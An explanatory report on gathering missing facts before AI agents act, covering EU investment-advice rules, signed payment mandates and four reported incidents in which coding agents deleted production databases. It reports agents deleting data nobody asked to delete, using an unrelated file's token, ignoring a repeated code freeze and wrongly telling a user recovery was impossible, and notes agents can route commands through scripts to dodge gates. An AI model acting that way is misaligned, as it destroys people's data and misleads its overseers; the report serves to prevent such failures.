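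The appropriateness test has a related weakness. An agent that fills in the broker's form could answer any question about how bonds work, so the answers would not show whether the client understands them. Under EU law, when one person acts for another, the firm assesses the representative's knowledge but the client's finances and objectives. That makes sense for a daughter managing her father's savings, but the provision refers to natural persons, not software. A broker that accepts orders from agents should at least put its questions to the client directly.

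Regulators have begun to address agents specifically. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned brokerage firms that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their behaviour. These suggestions concern supervision and do not expand the set of facts in a customer's profile.

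Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a payer enters matches the holder of the receiving account. If it doesn't, the bank warns the payer, who can still send the money. An agent could be stricter and hold the payment until someone has confirmed the account with the recipient by calling a known phone number.

Google released its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with payment companies including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol records the user's wishes in mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature, so nobody can alter them unnoticed. If the user is present for the purchase, they sign a mandate for the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy something later, the user first signs an intent mandate with limits such as a maximum price and a deadline. The merchant and the payment company can then check the purchase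 against what the user signed.

This solves part of the problem of authority. The agent can't claim afterwards that the user allowed €500 when the limit in the mandate is €200, and a gate can compare the two figures automatically. But a mandate contains only the limits somebody thought to include. A user might authorise two concert tickets for up to €200 and forget to exclude the weekend they are away. The agent could then buy tickets for that weekend, which would be useless to the user even though the signature was valid and the purchase respected every limit.

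An intake before signing could fill some of these gaps by asking about dates, refunds and anything the purchase must not affect. The user would then sign the answers as part of the mandate. Two or three questions are probably enough for a concert ticket, but decisions about someone's savings require more.

### "Move my savings into something safer"

In this invented example, a user in the EU has €40,000 in a stock fund and tells an agent to "move my savings into something safer". The user does not mention that they need €35,000 for a house deposit in eight months, owe €2,000 on a credit card at 19% interest, and would owe 25% tax on a gain of €12,000 if they sold the whole fund.

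The agent might reasonably choose a fund of ten-year government bonds, since governments are unlikely to default. But the price of such a fund falls by roughly 8% if interest rates rise by one percentage point. In that case the €40,000 would become €36,800. After €3,000 in tax, the user would have €33,800, which is €1,200 short of the deposit, and would still owe the card debt.

With the missing facts, the agent could find a better plan, such as putting €35,000 in an account that keeps its value and allows withdrawals, using €2,000 to pay off the card, and setting aside €3,000 for tax. If the user instead had no debts and needed the money in 20 years, selling all the shares could be the riskier choice, because at 2% inflation, cash that earned no interest would lose about a third of its purchasing power over that time. The agent therefore can't determine what "safer" means for the user until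 it knows when they need the money.

| Missing fact | Under the suitability test | Under the appropriateness test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon: eight months | The firm must ask how long the client wants to hold the investment | Not covered |
| Debt: €2,000 at 19% | Covered, where relevant, by "regular financial commitments" | Not covered |
| Tax: €3,000 on the sale | Not named, but a cost of switching | Not covered |

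**Under the hard rule**, an agent belonging to an investment firm that advises the user or manages their portfolio may not recommend or buy the bond fund while the necessary facts are missing. It could look up the card payments if the user has given it access to their bank account, and then ask when they will need the money. Meanwhile, it could explain in general terms how bond funds, deposits and money-market funds differ.

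The hard rule doesn't guarantee the best plan. The firm could record a card payment of €60 a month as a regular commitment without noting the interest rate, and not realise that paying off the debt is the best use of €2,000. It could also overlook tax, which FINRA's list names but the EU's doesn't, although a firm that ignored a €3,000 tax bill would struggle to show that the benefits of switching exceeded the costs. An organisation writing its own intake should include separate rows for the interest rate on debts and the tax due on a sale.

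**Under the warning rule**, the user's own agent picks the bond fund and sends the order to a broker that gives no advice. If the test applies, the broker asks about the user's knowledge and experience, and someone who has owned funds for years would probably pass without a warning. The broker may be able to skip the test for a standard retail bond fund, and in either case neither the agent nor the broker has a duty to ask about the house.

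The outcome would be little better if the agent had chosen a complex product and the broker had issued a warning. The agent might read the warning and proceed without telling the user. Even if it passed the warning on, hearing that the product may not be appropriate would give the user no reason to mention the deposit. The broker could write a more useful warning by stating the risk and asking for the missing information: "This fund can lose value within a year. When do you need the money?"

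## Intake before changes to computer systems

EU law lists what an adviser must find out before giving investment advice, but no general law does this for an engineer deleting a database. Engineers rely instead on habits such as previewing a change or testing a backup. In four accidents between July 2025 and July 2026, an agent made a change without such precautions.

### PocketOS: a staging repair that reached production

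On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it found that a login credential did not match. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token, which software uses like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the production database with a single request, which took nine seconds.

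The agent did not know that the volume belonged to production, which it could have learned from Railway's records. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but someone can look in the log for the checks this one mentions. An intake would very probably have caught the error, provided the agent could not bypass it.

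PocketOS's recent backups disappeared with the volume, so the company restored a three-month-old one. Customers arrived that Saturday at car-rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. It has since recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

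### A production database in the test slot

On 28 July 2026, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal project. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) collects the developer's post and two later write-ups. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure matched to the program that uses it. It ran the command `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the live database where Prisma expected the address of a disposable one. Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

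Will Madden, who works on Prisma, explains the mechanism in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all earlier changes in a "shadow database", which they empty at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply a database address.

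The agent needed to know which database the address led to and that the command would erase the data there. It could have checked the address in its own settings and the command's effect in Prisma's documentation, which warns against using one address for both purposes. But an intake would have helped only if this command had triggered one. The name "diff" suggests a comparison, so a rule for "deletions" would probably have missed it. The rule has to cover any command that can erase data, whatever its name.

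A user of Google's Antigravity describes a similar loss in *Critical Bug Report*. Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly deleted every table in the user's database while trying to reset an administrator's password. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to Claude.

### The state file that came back

Terraform is a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. It records what it has built in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as nonexistent. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The same Terraform setup managed the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Claude had advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

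*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Terraform planned to build everything again because the state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the build partway. Claude began deleting the duplicates one by one, while Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler method. That command deletes every resource listed in the state file, which now described the course platform.

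Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but bringing back the old file did more harm. If the newer file had been in place, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

Claude needed to know what the state file contained at that moment. Terraform can list the file's contents and preview a destruction without carrying it out. An intake immediately before the command would probably have caught the error, because the list would have included a database that was not among the duplicates. The file changed after the cleanup began, so an intake at the start would have missed the error.

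Grigorev saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy`, thought it logical and let it go ahead, so an approval prompt might not have helped. The words "course database" in a list of things to delete would have been harder to overlook.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had ordered a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some queries came back empty.

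The agent had already been told about the freeze many times. Asking at intake whether a freeze was in force would therefore have added nothing unless a gate blocked changes when the answer was yes, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

SaaStr had also assumed that the preview and production versions of its app used separate databases, but they shared one. If the agent had asked whether the data was live, SaaStr could have given an honest but wrong answer. Checking the database address each version used would have revealed the shared database.

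Afterwards, the agent said that recovery was impossible, and SaaStr nearly believed it, although Replit could roll the database back. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes, but the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on it. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced separate databases for development and production.

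### How much a missing fact explains

In all four cases, the agent also had access it did not need for its task, or the company had not separated systems that should have been separate.

| Incident | What would have stopped it without an intake | How the data came back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | No token within the agent's reach that could delete production volumes | Railway recovered it |
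| Prisma | No production login for the agent | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of it |
| Terraform | A separate setup for the new website, or deletion protection on the database | AWS found a copy that the customer could not see |
| Replit | Separate databases for development and production | Rollback |

Any of these measures would have worked even if the agent had never asked a question, so a company with limited time should adopt them before adding an intake. Replit has since adopted the most direct one, and its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database.

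Limiting access can be difficult. Crane complains that a token PocketOS had created to manage web addresses could also delete volumes. In Abdelwahab's post, Railway replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it full access. These limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab does not describe a token that can change web addresses but not delete data. A token limited to production might therefore still have destroyed the volume.

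Backups determined how much harm the mistakes did. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared with the database, as PocketOS's did, and the platform was down for 24 hours while AWS restored its hidden copy. A recent backup outside the agent's reach would have shortened both interruptions but not prevented them.

An intake is most useful when an agent legitimately has the power to do damage. Grigorev's agent had that power because its job was to delete infrastructure. An agent with permission to clear staging volumes has it too, so permissions would not protect the billing records on staging-02.

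An agent can have the right information and still take the wrong action. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

People chose to publicise these four incidents, so the sample cannot show how often missing facts cause losses compared with broad permissions or poor backups. It probably overrepresents small companies, where one person often holds every password and nobody reviews the setup.

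### What to check before a change

Established practice before a risky change is to confirm the environment and target, preview the change, test the backup, write down how to reverse the change, and find out who depends on the system.

**Environment and target.** An agent can't reliably tell a development database from a production one by the names in its settings. In Replit's system, the development and production versions of an app both read their database address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each. Another setting can read "production" in the development workspace because it describes Replit's platform rather than the app. Replit suggests checking the database for a record that someone has just created in the live app. If the record is there, the database is the live one. Comparing addresses also works, but two addresses for the same database can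 differ slightly, so looking for identical text could miss a match. Replit tells users to compare the part that identifies the database's host.

Prisma 8, released after these incidents began, uses a different check. Each database carries a marker with the version of its structure, and a planned change runs only if the marker shows the version it was written for. Madden says this stops a change aimed at the wrong database. It should when the versions differ, but if a staging copy and a production database are at the same version, a change meant for one would pass the check on the other.

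A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Terraform prints a plan, and Railway can collect changes for review before they take effect. For a change to a database's structure, a stronger version runs the change on a copy of production and tests the app there, which Replit offers before publishing.

A preview can be wrong if its inputs are incomplete. Without its state file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to create them again. That plan still gave Grigorev the first sign of trouble. In the Prisma case, the planning step itself erased the data, so an agent should run previews with a login that cannot change production.

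The scope of what a person or agent accepts after a preview also matters. Madden describes an incident in which a request for one new field ended with 87 deleted tables. The tool had warned of data loss, but its error message also included the option for ignoring the warning. In Prisma 8, accepting a destructive update covers only the deletions in the current plan. The same limit would suit an intake, so that approval to delete two duplicate servers does not cover anything else the command finds.

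**Backup.** A list of backups does not prove that any of them works. DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software, states in *State of DevOps 2019* that making backups without practising a restore is useless. Only 40% of its respondents tested disaster recovery on production systems at least once a year.

Grigorev now tests a restore every night. AWS makes its usual backup at two o'clock, and an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database responds, then switches the database off and keeps it as a spare. This shows that the restore works, but it would not reveal damage to other tables. The backups also have to survive the planned command, so Grigorev keeps some outside Terraform's control.

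A rollback plan should state the steps for reversing a change and how long they remain possible. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a volume's deletion, but deletions requested through its API, which programs use, took effect immediately. An agent that had read about the dashboard could have wrongly recorded a 48-hour window for its own API request. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

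An agent can find some of the systems that depend on a resource by checking its current connections, but people may know of others. DORA reports that recovery exercises involving several teams reveal connections that many people had forgotten. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's financial regulator reviewed more than a million changes at financial firms. It found that firms with fewer incidents drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand what a change might affect.

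Software can verify much of this list, though every item leaves something to a person:

| Item | What a machine can verify | What a person has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment and target | The database's host, the volume's identifier and its newest records | Whether the requester meant this system |
| Dry run | Which objects the command would create, change or delete | Whether that is a sensible result |
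| Backup | Its date, its location and whether a restore works | How much recent data the company can afford to lose |
| Rollback | Whether the steps work on a copy, and the time limit | When to stop and reverse the change |
| Dependents | Open connections and recent use | Rare jobs, legal duties and plans for the data |

In the four incidents, the machine-checkable column alone would have exposed the danger. The staging volume is a harder case because its intake also needs an answer from the billing team.

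### What research on change approval found

Many large organisations already require permission before a change to a computer system. A change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from outside the team proposing the change, reviews each proposal and approves or rejects it. If such boards prevented failures, that would be a reason to send an agent's changes to one.

DORA's survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It found support for the opposite effect, in which approvals slow the work, so teams group changes into larger batches, which fail more often. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software.

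The comparison comes from a survey, and an organisation with frequent failures may add approvals in response, which would make the approvals look harmful. DORA's measure of performance also includes speed, so any process that takes time lowers a team's score to some extent. The finding on failures is more relevant to an intake than the figure of 2.6, but a lack of evidence for a benefit does not prove there is none.

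The regulator's data on actual changes raise a similar doubt. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. Major changes still led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The higher rate does not show that review failed, because major changes are more complex. The approval rate may be high partly because teams withdrew their worst proposals before the boards saw them. But the boards approve proposals about as often as Claude Code's users accept permission prompts, and the regulator questions how well the boards work as a safeguard.

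This evidence doesn't count against automated checks, because DORA studied approval by people outside the team. It recommends replacing much of that approval with review by a colleague and with automation. One of its examples, which is close to a precondition gate, is a check that stops any change that would raise costs above a set limit, even if a colleague has approved it. DORA's current guidance also advises against treating all changes alike and favours extra scrutiny for those that an analysis flags as high-risk.

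The research does apply to the intake items that wait for a person. If an agent needs a reply from three teams before every change, the intake is effectively a change advisory board. Like human teams, agents might also bundle fifty changes into one script to avoid fifty intakes, which would make each failure larger. The agent should ask other teams only about specific facts, such as whether anyone still uses the invoices, and only before changes that are hard to reverse.

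Agents strengthen the case for automation because they produce more changes than a board could read. Google Cloud (2025), presenting DORA's later research, reports that software delivery tends to be less stable where people use more AI. It attributes this to more changes passing through weak controls, and its remedies include automated testing and fast feedback. This is also a correlation, and it concerns AI use in general rather than agents with access to production.

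### The PocketOS command with an intake

The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a web request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Suppose a gate had held it back until the agent completed an intake. Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts supply most of the answers:

| Item | Value | Where the agent could have found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Delete the whole volume | The command |
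| Who asked for it | Nobody | The engineer's instructions |
| Environment | Production | Railway's record of the volume |
| System using the volume | The production database | Railway's record of the volume |
| Latest backup that would survive | Three months old, as far as the company could tell | The list of backups and Railway's documentation |
| Way to undo the deletion | None through the API | Railway's documentation or support staff |
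| Purpose of the token | Managing web addresses | The person who created it |

The second row alone is enough to stop the command, because the agent was supposed to be working in staging and could not cite a request for a deletion. The third row would have mattered more if the gate had only referred the question to an engineer. An engineer asked to approve "delete the volume to fix the staging login" might well agree, but seeing "production" next to the request would give them a reason to refuse.

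The last row is not on the list for the staging volume, and this incident is a good reason to add it. Using a token from an unrelated file suggests that the agent is exceeding its authority, even if the token works.

The harder problem is making sure the command triggers the gate. Cursor sent its request from a command line rather than through a special tool for deleting volumes, so a gate attached to such a tool would never have run. The harness could search each command for `volumeDelete`, but an agent can put the same request in a script. Crane argues that enforcement belongs in the hosting company's own systems, which every deletion must reach, and wants a confirmation there that an agent cannot complete by itself.

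Railway's main response was the 48-hour delay, which protects customers without establishing any facts. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it would not help when a mistake takes more than 48 hours to notice.

If the deletion had been blocked, the agent would still have had a mismatched credential. It could then have asked the engineer the question the task called for: "The staging login is failing. Which credential should I use?"
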